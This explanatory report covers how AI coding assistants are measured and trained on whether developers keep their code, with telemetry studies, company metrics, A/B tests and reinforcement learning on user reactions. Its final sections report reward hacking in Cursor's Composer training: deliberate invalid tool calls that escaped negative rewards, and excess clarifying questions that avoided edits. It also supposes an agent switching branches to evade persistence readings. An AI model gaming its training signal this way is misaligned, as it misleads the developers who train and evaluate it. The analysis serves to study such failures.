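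The correlations also compare developers, whereas a company usually wants to compare suggestions or models. Some developers may be easy to please, and so both accept more suggestions and agree more strongly that Copilot helps. Some evidence suggests that acceptance is partly a habit. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 logged interactions at a large technology company. Developers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions were more likely to accept the next one, and this history was among the most important inputs to a model predicting acceptance.

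Jiang and colleagues also considered how heavily developers had edited the suggestions they accepted in the past, assuming that fewer edits may mean greater satisfaction. But they don't list editing among the developer characteristics that differed significantly between accepted and rejected suggestions. This doesn't support the assumption, although accepting the next suggestion is an imperfect sign of satisfaction with the previous one.

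The 2022 results suggest that acceptance rate is a better measure than persistence of which users feel helped. They provide little evidence about which measure better identifies code that will be useful in a year.

### Accepting first and checking later

Observations of programmers at work support persistence as a measure of usefulness. In labelled recordings of 21 programmers using the 2022 Copilot, Mozannar and colleagues found 61 moments when a programmer put off thinking about a suggestion. The programmers accepted 98 percent of these suggestions, compared with 34 percent of suggestions overall.

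Programmers had a 53 percent chance of editing an accepted suggestion if they had put off checking it, compared with 18 percent if they had checked it first. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the two groups of suggestions were about equally long (76 and 69 characters on average).

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that this behaviour inflates acceptance rates. They recommend counting the accepted suggestions that survive in the codebase for a certain time, such as ten minutes.

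The study's data give good reason to wait, but not for ten minutes in particular. When programmers put off checking a suggestion, about half the time they checked it immediately after accepting it. Including this later checking raised the median verification time for these suggestions from 2 seconds to 6.5, and the mean from 3 seconds to 15. A 30-second window would probably catch many of the resulting edits. The study couldn't have tested a ten-minute window properly, because the programmers spent an average of only 12 minutes on their assigned tasks.

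The study also didn't check whether the suggestions that survived were the ones programmers valued. In a questionnaire afterwards, 16 of the 21 participants agreed that they were more productive with Copilot, and 6 said they were concerned about the quality of their code. The sample was small and there was no comparison group working without Copilot, so these answers can't show which measure is better.

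The two Copilot studies are compatible because Mozannar and colleagues looked at individual suggestions, while Ziegler and colleagues compared developers. A developer may accept a rough draft, rewrite half of it and still find it useful.

### Deletions and heavy edits in Ansible Lightspeed

Red Hat's definition of acceptance took later edits into account. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant for Ansible, a language for automating the setup and management of computer systems. A user describes a task in a sentence, and a small model (350 million parameters) suggests about six lines of code. The data covers 62,099 suggestions made from April 2023 to May 2024 to 3,910 people who had used the service on more than one day.

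These users accepted 65.9 percent of the suggestions. Sahoo and colleagues also calculated a "strong acceptance rate", which excludes a suggestion if the user deletes it, edits at least half of it, or changes its module name, the term that determines what the task does. That rate was 49.1 percent.

| What happened to the suggestion | Number | Share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and left unedited | 24,811 | 40.0% |
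| Accepted with minor edits | 5,672 | 9.1% |
| Accepted, then deleted | 7,436 | 12.0% |
| Accepted, then heavily edited | 2,713 | 4.4% |
| Accepted with minor edits, but a different module | 306 | 0.5% |
| Not accepted | 21,161 | 34.1% |

Deletions account for most of the gap between the two rates, and Sahoo and colleagues can't tell why users deleted the code. They suggest that the grey preview text may have been hard to review, so users accepted it to read it properly. Mozannar and colleagues also gave this as one reason for checking later. Users may also have been trying out different descriptions and discarding the results. If users deleted code after reading it properly, it was probably wrong or unwanted, but if they were trying out descriptions, a deletion may only mean that they were still exploring.

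The rule about module names is a sensible attempt to measure meaning as well as text. A wrong module usually makes the rest of the suggestion wrong, even if the user changes only one word. But the rule also applies to harmless edits. Across all accepted suggestions, including the heavily edited ones, users changed the module name 1,710 times. In 346 of those cases, they only shortened it, for example from `ansible.builtin.debug` to `debug`, which refers to the same module. In at least 211 others, they reorganised the surrounding code, and Sahoo and colleagues think the suggestion probably inspired the new structure.

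Sahoo and colleagues believe that strong acceptance is closer to what users would call acceptance, but they didn't test this. They collected star ratings from 605 users, of whom 57 percent gave four or five stars and 27 percent gave one or two. They report these separately from the editing data, so readers can't tell whether people who kept more code gave higher ratings. The ratings also reflect much besides the code. Two thirds of the negative comments came from people who couldn't get the service to work, and only 16 percent were about poor suggestions.

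All three telemetry and observation studies concern completion tools from 2022 to 2024. They are still useful for understanding how people treat suggestions that appear as they type, but their findings may not apply to developers who give an agent a whole task.

### How much agent code reaches a commit

A commit is a natural place to check how much of an agent's code the developer kept. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that records each session and links it to the resulting commits. The sessions date from January to September 2026, and about 69 percent used Anthropic's Claude Code.

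The researchers replay every change an agent made to a file and label each line by whether the agent wrote it. They compare the result with the committed file and calculate two rates. *Coding efficiency* is the share of all lines the agent wrote that reached the commit. The *code survival rate* is the same share, but excludes lines that the agent itself later replaced.

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, the user objects to 20 of them, and the agent replaces those with 20 new ones. The user then deletes 30 lines and commits the other 70. The agent wrote 120 lines in total, so coding efficiency is 70 out of 120, or 58 percent. The survival rate is 70 out of 100. Like Cursor's Keep Rate, coding efficiency counts a correction against the agent even if the agent makes it.

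Overall, coding efficiency was 59.4 percent and the survival rate was 65.4 percent. Most of the loss came from users, who deleted about 30 percent of what the agents wrote. Agents overwrote about another 8 percent, typically after a user had pushed back.

In the first release of the data, in April 2026, coding efficiency was 44.3 percent. Better agents may explain some of the 15-point rise over five months, but the sample also changed considerably. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85 to 69 percent.

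Baumann and colleagues separate "vibe coding", in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, from collaborative sessions, in which the developer wrote more of it. Users kept a larger share of the agent's code when vibe coding, but that code did worse on other measures.

| | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|
| Coding efficiency | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Code survival rate | 62.6% | 69.9% |
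| New security findings per 1,000 added lines | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |

Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher efficiency could mean that the agents' code suited the task better or that users examined it less. The security findings make the second explanation more plausible. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, found about three times as many new problems per line in vibe-coded commits. This fits the inspection model, which predicts that more code and more faults survive when people check less.

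This evidence isn't proof, because developers chose how to work and may have chosen vibe coding for different kinds of project. Two of Semgrep's rules also produced almost half of the findings. The more frequent one flags build scripts that refer to outside code by a label that can later point to different code, which matters for security but has little bearing on whether the program works.

In the Claude Code transcripts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46 percent of their prompts, and this share was about the same in every coding mode. Vibe coders kept 9 percentage points more of the agent's output without complaining noticeably less. They were clearly checking the agent's work in some way, but they may have been judging the running program instead of the code, in which case they would notice a broken button but not a security flaw.

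A comparison of two groups is weak evidence. A more informative test would be whether users push back less in individual sessions where they keep more code. Many transcripts are available for this. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of misalignment between developers and agents, combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports agents' chat histories.

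SWE-chat also includes a success score from 0 to 100 for each session, but this wouldn't be an independent test of retention. A language model assigns the score, with instructions to treat commits as a strong positive sign in sessions where the user wanted code. Sessions that end in a commit would therefore tend to score higher even if users were no happier with them.

The survival figures have errors in both directions. If a user abandons everything the agent wrote, the session may never reach the public record, so the true rates are probably lower. A user may also delete the agent's code and put something similar elsewhere, which makes the figures too low. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions for this and found that 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. Even if the other 8 all deserved credit, efficiency would rise by only about 2 points. The check couldn't detect code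 that was useful but not kept, such as a short script that an agent writes to reproduce a bug.

Some of the help agents give leaves no code to count. In a quarter of sessions, the developer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for things like debugging, managing versions or understanding the codebase. Questions about existing code were the most common specific type of request, at 18 percent of prompts. Baumann and colleagues exclude sessions with no committed agent code from their efficiency figures. A company that counted those sessions as zero retention would penalise the agent for answering questions.

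## How companies use retention to choose between models

GitHub optimised the original Copilot for acceptance rate. GitHub's *Research* (2022) presented this as the usage measure most closely linked to perceived productivity in the survey by Ziegler and colleagues. The company later added accepted-and-retained characters (ARC) to avoid favouring short, simple suggestions.

### GitHub's move to retained characters

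A later custom completion model raised ARC by 20 percent and acceptance rate by 12 percent. If both are relative changes and GitHub counts ARC per suggestion shown, the higher acceptance rate would by itself raise ARC by about 12 percent. The remaining 7 percent (1.20 / 1.12 = 1.07) would mean each accepted suggestion left more text in the file, because it was longer or because developers deleted less. If GitHub counts ARC per developer, some of the gain may come from the new model's 35 percent lower latency, which probably let developers see more suggestions before they continued typing.

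GitHub tests a candidate model in three stages. Offline, it inserts the model's suggestions into code that has good automated tests, then checks whether the result builds and passes the tests. A separate language model also scores the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. Next, internal developers and partners try models side by side and comment on readability, trust and "taste". Finally, GitHub runs an A/B test on real users, measuring ARC, acceptance rate, latency and how often completions appear. It releases a model only if the A/B test shows statistically significant improvements.

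GitHub chose between models differently for next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code. In its post about training those models, GitHub describes the same three stages but reports no retention figure. In A/B tests, it tracks how often suggestions appear, how often developers accept or hide them, and latency. The first three columns below are GitHub's. The last is the product of the shown and acceptance rates, assuming both changes are relative and the number of opportunities stayed the same.

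| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The November model had the largest rise in acceptance rate, but developers probably accepted slightly fewer edits from it than from the previous model. That could still be an improvement, because developers had complained about too many suggestions before the May release, and showing fewer bad ones saves them time. But someone who saw only the acceptance rate would think the November release helped more than the April one, which probably increased accepted edits by almost a third.

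### Codeium's characters per opportunity

Codeium, a rival maker of completion tools, objected to acceptance rate for this reason. The company later renamed itself Windsurf and is now part of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Codeium's *The Golden Metrics* proposes a different measure, characters per opportunity (CPO):

CPO = attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token

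The attempt rate is the share of opportunities in which the tool tries to make a suggestion. The feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the developer. Some don't because they come too late or the tool withholds them. The last two terms convert accepted suggestions into characters. A token is a small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes.

Codeium used CPO to evaluate an autocomplete model with 60 percent more parameters than the one before it. In an A/B test, the larger model's acceptance rate was several percentage points higher, but the model was also slower, which lowered the feedback rate enough to reduce CPO overall. Codeium gives no exact figures, but if acceptance rose from 30 to 33 percent while the feedback rate fell from 60 to 50 percent, for example, CPO would fall by about 8 percent. Codeium had to make the model faster before it was worth releasing.

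About a third of opportunities occur when the developer is typing in the middle of a line. Codeium's CPO there was 0.30, compared with 1.78 at the end of a line. A tool could therefore raise its acceptance rate by never making mid-line suggestions. Codeium claimed that its competitors did this, though it had a commercial interest in saying so.

CPO doesn't measure whether developers keep the code they accept. If a developer accepts a 400-character function to read it properly and deletes it a minute later, CPO counts all 400 characters. A model that writes long, plausible drafts could therefore score well even if developers keep little of them. Codeium's further claim that nobody could raise CPO substantially by cutting corners is too strong.

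### The share of committed code

Codeium's second measure, percentage of code written (PCW), does depend on retention. Cognition's *The Art of Analytics* explains that if a developer accepts five lines and changes or deletes three before committing, the tool gets credit for two. On this basis, 44.6 percent of newly committed code came unmodified from Codeium. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* gives a later formula in bytes:

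PCW = 100 × W / (W + D)

W is the new code that came from accepted AI output and remains at the commit, and D is the new code the developer typed. When a developer edits the AI's text, the new bytes count towards D. Large pastes and file moves count towards neither.

In June 2025 the company began counting code from its agent in PCW, which rose sharply overnight. Cognition now tells customers to expect a PCW of at least 85 percent, and often 95. Its own staff had a PCW of 95 percent in the Windsurf editor, which has an agent, and 41 percent in the plugins without one.

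PCW can fall when an agent improves, although Cognition argues that it can't raise the metric except by improving the product. Suppose an agent writes 95 of every 100 new bytes, and a new version delivers the same features with half as much code by reusing existing functions. W falls from 95 to 47.5 and D stays at 5, so PCW falls from 95 to about 90 percent, even though the codebase is better. Cognition acknowledges that documentation and boilerplate (routine code that follows a standard pattern) raise PCW, and that the metric doesn't count deletions of old code or anything developers change after the commit. It believes such later changes happen, but has heard anecdotally that they are very infrequent.

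Other companies offer similar figures with different definitions. JetBrains divides committed AI-generated lines by all committed lines. Sourcegraph's *Percentage of code written (PCW) by Cody* has the same name as Codeium's measure, but it counts code when the assistant inserts it into the editor, so it does not measure retention.

Windsurf counted retained lines to compare models. Cognition's *SWE-1* describes an experiment in which users didn't know which model they had and each kept the same model throughout. One measure was the average number of lines per user per day that Windsurf's agent wrote and the user accepted and retained for a fixed but unspecified time. The news site InfoQ (2025) reported that the results showed developers actively using and retaining SWE-1, Windsurf's own model.

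A daily total of kept lines depends on how often people use a model, how much it writes and how much of that they keep. A model that writes 200 lines a day, of which users keep 60 percent, scores 120, while one that writes 110 lines, of which users keep 90 percent, scores 99. The total suits Windsurf's aim of capturing repeated use, but it can't show which model's code needs less correction. Windsurf also reported the agent's share of changes to files it had edited, which partly adjusts for how often people used the agent.

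### Keep Rate and users' replies

Cursor mostly uses retention to test its harness, the software around a model that assembles its prompt and carries out its actions. Heule and Katz describe A/B tests in which users get different versions of the harness. Latency, token use and the number of actions are easy to count but don't show whether the agent did a good job, so Cursor uses Keep Rate and a language model that reads what the user types after the agent's first response. A user who moves on to the next feature is probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error message probably isn't.

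The two measures each catch some problems that the other misses. If a developer rewrites half a function without complaining, only Keep Rate reflects the problem. If the function itself is fine but the agent forgot to connect it to the rest of the program, the developer may complain and still keep every line. Neither measure detects duplicated code that works.

Cursor tested a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, so that the agent could continue with a shorter history. The difference in quality was negligible, and the company shelved the idea. Heule and Katz don't give the Keep Rate for either group, so readers can't tell how large a difference the test could have detected.

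In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Jain (2025) reports results from another Cursor test. Both groups used the same model, but only one group's agent could search the codebase by meaning as well as by matching text. With this tool, code retention was 0.3 percent higher overall and 2.6 percent higher in codebases of at least 1,000 files. Dissatisfied follow-up requests were 2.2 percent more common without it. The pattern is plausible, because finding the right file is harder in a large codebase and many requests need no search. Jain doesn't give the time interval, the starting level or the margin of error, or say whether 0.3 percent is a relative change.

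The result also went out of date. Cursor has since removed semantic search. Its staff explained in Alphayellowcat's forum thread, *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, that newer models had become so good at searching for exact text that the separate tool no longer helped meaningfully. An A/B test measures the effect of a change on the models and users of the time, so a company has to repeat the test when the models or users change.

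### Survival as a guardrail in VS Code

Microsoft's VS Code team also combines benchmarks, internal testing and A/B tests. Kasper (2026) argues in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* that public benchmarks are no longer enough to judge the best models. OpenAI stopped reporting results on one of them, SWE-bench Verified, after finding that models could sometimes reproduce the correct answers from memory.

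The VS Code team has published one A/B test in unusual detail (VS Code, 2026). It worked with OpenAI to make the GPT-5.5 agent search less before its first edit. They wrote two new versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. One added a short reminder, and the other was a longer set of instructions to form a hypothesis, make a small edit and test it immediately. For two weeks, the two new prompts and the existing one each received a quarter of the agent's traffic.

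About 90 percent of the characters the agent wrote were still in the file after ten minutes, and about 87 percent were committed. The table compares the longer prompt with the existing one. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the longer prompt had no effect.

| Measure | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Survival at 10 minutes | −0.41 points | 0.0493 |
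| Survival at commit | +0.57 points | 0.1533 |
| Median time to first edit | 3.9 seconds faster | Below 0.001 |
| Time to first edit, 95th percentile | 38.8 seconds faster | Below 0.001 |
| Agent actions per request | 2.04 fewer | Below 0.001 |

The p-values imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly −0.8 to 0.0 points for survival at ten minutes and −0.2 to +1.4 points for survival at commit. The team made fourteen comparisons (seven measures for each of two prompts), and chance alone would make 0.7 of them significant on average, so the ten-minute loss is weak evidence by itself. The shorter prompt lost almost as much (0.37 points), which makes a real loss somewhat more believable. But the team compared both prompts with the same control group, so an unusually good result in that group would have made both look worse.

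The team released the longer prompt anyway. It used survival as a guardrail, a measure that should stay roughly the same while a change improves something else. The team judged that much faster edits and fewer actions were worth a possible loss of four characters in every thousand. Cursor's summarisation test also weighed quality against cost, but there the company was deciding whether to pay more for better quality.

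Microsoft has also used survival to compare models. *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (Xu, 2026) reports results for Microsoft's small coding model, which serves as the baseline, and four others.

| Model | Survival after 10 minutes | Survival at commit | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2% | −8% | −10% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −3% | −8% | −7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +3% | +3% | +4% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | +4% | +6% | −6% |

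The choice of measure changes the ranking. Kimi has the best survival of the five models but a lower acceptance rate than Microsoft's model. Measuring at the commit also widens the gap between Microsoft's model and the two weakest models from 2 or 3 percent to 8 percent.

Users chose their own model in this comparison, so it wasn't an A/B test. Someone who picks a small, cheap model may give it easier tasks, and easy code is more likely to survive. Xu acknowledges the problem and describes separate A/B tests in which Copilot assigned the model automatically. In those tests, users of Microsoft's model were 6 percent more likely to return within two days than users of GPT-5.4 Mini, and 11 percent more likely than users of Claude Haiku 4.5. But Xu reports only engagement, return visits and token use from those tests, so they don't confirm the survival figures.

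### Four uses of the signal

Companies can use a retention measure in four ways:

- As a **dashboard figure**, it shows customers how much code the tool contributes.
- As a **gate for shipping**, it helps decide whether a new version replaces the old one.
- As a **filter on training data**, it selects edits that users kept, so that the next model learns to imitate them.
- As a **reward**, it enters reinforcement learning directly.

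The table lists the measures each company has said it uses for these purposes, including measures other than retention. A dash means the accounts discussed here mention no measure.

| Company | Dashboard | Shipping gate | Training-data filter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, completions | Acceptance rate | ARC, acceptance rate, latency | Examples from telemetry, retention not mentioned | Quality, relevance, helpfulness |
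| GitHub, next edits | – | Acceptance and hide rates, latency | Language models remove ambiguous or uninformative samples | Scores from a language model |
| Microsoft, VS Code agent | – | Survival at 10 minutes and at commit | Usage signals, exact role unspecified | – |
| Cursor | – | Keep Rate, users' replies | – | Users' reactions |
| Codeium, later Windsurf | PCW | CPO | – | – |
| JetBrains | AI share of committed lines | – | – | – |
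| Anthropic | Merged pull requests and lines involving Claude Code | – | – | – |

The easiest uses to find are in dashboards. GitHub's guide for customers still presents a rising acceptance rate as a sign of growing trust and usefulness, although its engineers have stopped relying on that measure alone. Anthropic counts merged pull requests that contain at least one line written with Claude Code. A merge shows that the team kept the code at that point, but a pull request with one such line counts as much as one with a thousand.

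None of these companies says it filters training data by retention. In 2021 GitHub said telemetry might supply positive and negative examples for improving its models, but did not say how it would choose them. Xu says Microsoft will improve its coding model with usage signals from consumer plans, which could serve as a filter for training data, as a reward or as a source of better test tasks. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* describes the last of these uses, where the company tested versions of the model, during training, on tasks adapted from real Copilot use.

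GitHub says it measures retention in production, but doesn't say it uses retention as the training reward. Cursor has trained on users' reactions, and Jackson and colleagues report that this training increased edit persistence by 2.28 percent.

A flawed measure generally does more damage as a reward than as a gate. A gate is used to choose between versions that already exist, while a reward changes the model at every update, in whatever direction raises the score. Gates still favour versions that score well by luck. If a company tests thirty equally good candidates and each retention estimate has a standard error of 0.2 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.4 points better than average by chance, which is as large as the ten-minute loss in VS Code's experiment.

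### What an A/B test can establish

If randomly assigned groups differ in retention by more than chance would produce, the new model or prompt caused the difference, though perhaps by changing how closely people check the code. Comparing models that users chose themselves can't establish that the model caused the difference.

The size of an effect is hard to interpret without the starting level. Microsoft's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* reports that code survival rose 4 percent with the new version of its model, released on 11 August 2026 (Microsoft, *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash*, 2026). If the increase is relative and survival started at 90 percent, it rose to 93.6 percent, and the share of code that users removed fell from 10 percent to 6.4 percent, a drop of more than a third. If survival started at 50 percent, it rose to 52 percent, and the share removed fell from 50 percent to 48 percent,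 a drop of one twenty-fifth.

VS Code's prompt experiment is the main exception to this lack of detail, since its published results include retention levels, time windows and p-values. Even so, the levels are hard to compare with those from other tools. VS Code found that about 87 percent of an agent's characters reached a commit, while Baumann and colleagues found that 65 percent of lines survived. The two figures use different units and cover different tools, so the gap doesn't show that one set of agents wrote better code.

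The ten-minute window is also short for agents. In VS Code's experiment, the slowest 5 percent of requests took more than six minutes to produce a first edit, and an average request involved about 24 actions. A developer may still be waiting for the agent to finish when its early edits are first measured. Measuring survival at commit usually gives developers more time to read the code, but it also misses faults found after the commit.

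A company could track both groups' committed code in the version history for a year without keeping users on different models that long. None of these companies reports having done this, so their A/B tests don't measure how much work the code takes to maintain.

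## Training a model on whether its edits persist

In September 2025, Cursor described training Tab, its completion model, on real users' reactions, and in March 2026 it described doing the same for Composer, its agent model. SpaceX has since bought the company and on 30 November 2026 renamed the editor Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### The reward for Cursor Tab

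Cursor's Tab model predicts a developer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Often the next edit is impossible to predict, and the model should suggest nothing. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trained the model to recognise these cases.

Another option is a separate filter for suggestions. An early version of Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15 percent. Cursor preferred to train Tab itself to withhold some suggestions, so that the decision could use what the model had already learned about code.

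Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the developer has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. Jain's example reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises its average reward shows those suggestions and withholds the rest. Any other threshold t works the same way, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more, but Jain doesn't give the formula.

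The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If developers worked at the same pace as before, they accepted about 1 percent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main gain was fewer interruptions. With an old acceptance rate of 30 percent, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 30 percent. Jain does not report how long developers kept the code.

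### How the reward changes the model

Cursor used a policy gradient method. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, which here is Tab. The method lets the model behave somewhat randomly, sees which actions earn high rewards, and makes those actions more likely. It relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a) ]

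- s is the situation, meaning the state of the developer's code.
- a is the action, either a particular suggestion or showing nothing.
- θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s.
- R(s, a) is the reward, and J(θ) is the average reward.
- ∇ is the gradient, which gives the change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest.
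- E is an average over situations that users produce and actions that the current model takes.

The left side of the equation is the change in weights that would raise the average reward. Nobody can calculate it directly, because that would require knowing how developers would react to every possible suggestion. The right side needs only a sample of suggestions that developers actually saw. For each one, Cursor calculates the change in weights that would make that suggestion more likely and multiplies it by the reward. A negative reward reverses the change and makes the suggestion less likely.

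The average on the right is over actions taken by the current model, so the method needs on-policy data. Once Cursor updates the weights, the suggestions it has already collected are from the previous model, so it has to release the new version and collect new reactions. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce this method with open-source tools. RLinf's modified editor plugin records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still reading the suggestion. RLinf also couldn't use GRPO, a popular training method that compares several answers to the same request, because a user sees only one completion. Without that comparison, the rewards are noisier.

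RLinf didn't have enough users to run the experiment, so a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, higher than that of a model about 20 times its size. But the same kind of judge apparently provided both the training reward and the final score, so a model that had only learned what the judge scores highly would do well on both. These results show that the training method can raise a score, but they provide no evidence about real developers.

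### Replacing acceptance with persistence

Tab's example reward can be adapted to persistence by giving 0.75 only if the developer accepts the suggestion and it is still in the file at the end of the window. Cursor has not described such a reward for Tab, so the following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose developers accept a certain kind of suggestion 40 percent of the time and keep half of what they accept. Under the acceptance reward, the expected reward for showing it is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the model learns to show it. Rewarding persistence instead lowers this to 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the model learns to withhold it.

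The policy gradient gives the same answer when computed one user at a time. Suppose a single weight controls how often the model shows this suggestion, and the current chance is 50 percent. With the usual logistic formula for turning a weight into a probability, the gradient of the log probability is 0.5 when the model shows the suggestion. Multiplying this gradient by the reward shows how strongly each case pushes the weight up or down.

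| Outcome | Cases out of 1,000 | Push per case, acceptance reward | Push per case, persistence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model shows nothing | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer rejects the suggestion | 300 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Developer accepts, then removes it | 100 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| Developer accepts and keeps it | 100 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| **Total push** | 1,000 | **+37.5** | **−12.5** |

The result depends on the 100 suggestions that developers accept and then remove. Whether these deserve the full penalty is debatable, since a rough draft can be useful. If they scored 0 instead of −0.25, the total would be zero, and training would not push the model to show the suggestion more or less often.

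Some of the difference comes only from the threshold. A persistence rate can't be higher than the corresponding acceptance rate, so keeping the threshold at 25 percent makes the model show fewer suggestions. A company could lower it to 12.5 percent so that the model shows this suggestion again, but the model would still rank suggestions differently than one trained on acceptance. Suppose developers accept another kind of suggestion only 30 percent of the time but keep 90 percent of what they accept. That kind persists in 27 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for the first kind, so a persistence reward favours it even though developers accept it less often.

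Persistence also takes longer to measure. Checking after ten minutes would add little to Tab's cycle of up to two hours, but if Cursor waited a day, it would run 12 to 16 training steps before it knew whether a suggestion had persisted.

The signal may also be harder to detect. In the illustration, the expected reward is 0.15 for acceptance and −0.05 for persistence, but individual rewards vary widely around both averages. To be reasonably sure whether the average is positive or negative (two standard errors from zero), a company needs about 43 shown suggestions with the acceptance reward and about 256 with the persistence reward. Real training needs far more data because it adjusts billions of weights across very different situations.

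### Real-time training of Composer

Cursor calls its training on live use "real-time RL". It first used the technique on Tab and then adapted it to Composer, which carries out whole tasks. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
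3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the change.
4. It runs the new version through several sets of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users, and the cycle starts again.

The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Over a large batch, deletions unrelated to quality partly cancel out, as long as they affect all of Composer's behaviours about equally.

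The tests in step 4 are more realistic than most public benchmarks. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), CursorBench takes its tasks from real sessions by the company's engineers. The median task requires changing 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the task descriptions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor has separate tests for code quality and for "eager editing", where the agent changes code when the user only wanted a question answered. Cursor hasn't said whether it runs these separate tests as part of the five-hour cycle.

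Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with users of its Auto setting, which chooses a model on the user's behalf.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and it is encouraging that fewer users complained while more edits survived. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting levels, the margins of error or how long an edit had to last. The fall in latency also complicates the comparison, because people may complain less about a faster agent even if its code is the same.

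Cursor has not published the full reward formula. Jackson and colleagues say that part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes, but they don't mention a time window or how much weight edits have relative to users' messages. Persistence may be part of the reward or only a measure Cursor checks afterwards. The 2.28 percent increase in persistence is better evidence of improvement if persistence isn't in the reward, because otherwise training was designed to raise it.

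### Failures that came from a score of zero

Tab's reward is deliberately set to zero when the model suggests nothing, so that the model has an alternative to making a bad suggestion. In Composer's training, two other actions unintentionally gave the model the same kind of alternative.

The simpler case involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

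Discarding an example has the same effect on the policy gradient as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth −1, and Composer has a 30 percent chance of succeeding at a task. A valid attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is lower than the zero for a discarded broken call. Training therefore makes valid attempts at tasks like this less likely and the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, and a valid attempt would again be the better choice.

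This failure came from which examples Cursor counted, and would have occurred with any reward that could be negative. A model could exploit gaps in persistence measurements in the same way. For example, VS Code flags readings taken after a branch switch. If a company discarded those readings during training, an agent that can run version-control commands might learn to switch branches after making an edit that might not persist. No company has reported this.

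Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits has more to do with persistence. Some of these questions were useful, since an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, nothing pushed Composer back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say what the change was.

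One possible fix is to penalize questions. Suppose a kept edit scores 1, a removed edit scores −1, and a question scores 0. The model then earns more on average by editing only when the edit has more than a 50 percent chance of lasting, and it asks in all other cases. A penalty of 0.2 per question would lower that threshold to 40 percent. The penalty is hard to choose because the right number of questions depends on how clear users' requests are.

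A persistence rate would have made this failure look like progress. Suppose Composer gets 800 easy requests, where 90 percent of its edits last, and 200 risky ones, where 50 percent last. If it edits every time, 820 of 1,000 edits last, or 82 percent. If it asks a question on half the risky requests and those users give up, 770 of 900 edits last, or 86 percent. The rate rises by almost 4 points, even though no edit is better and users keep 50 fewer edits. Anyone who uses a persistence rate as a reward therefore also needs to track how often the agent edits.

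### Failures that came from length

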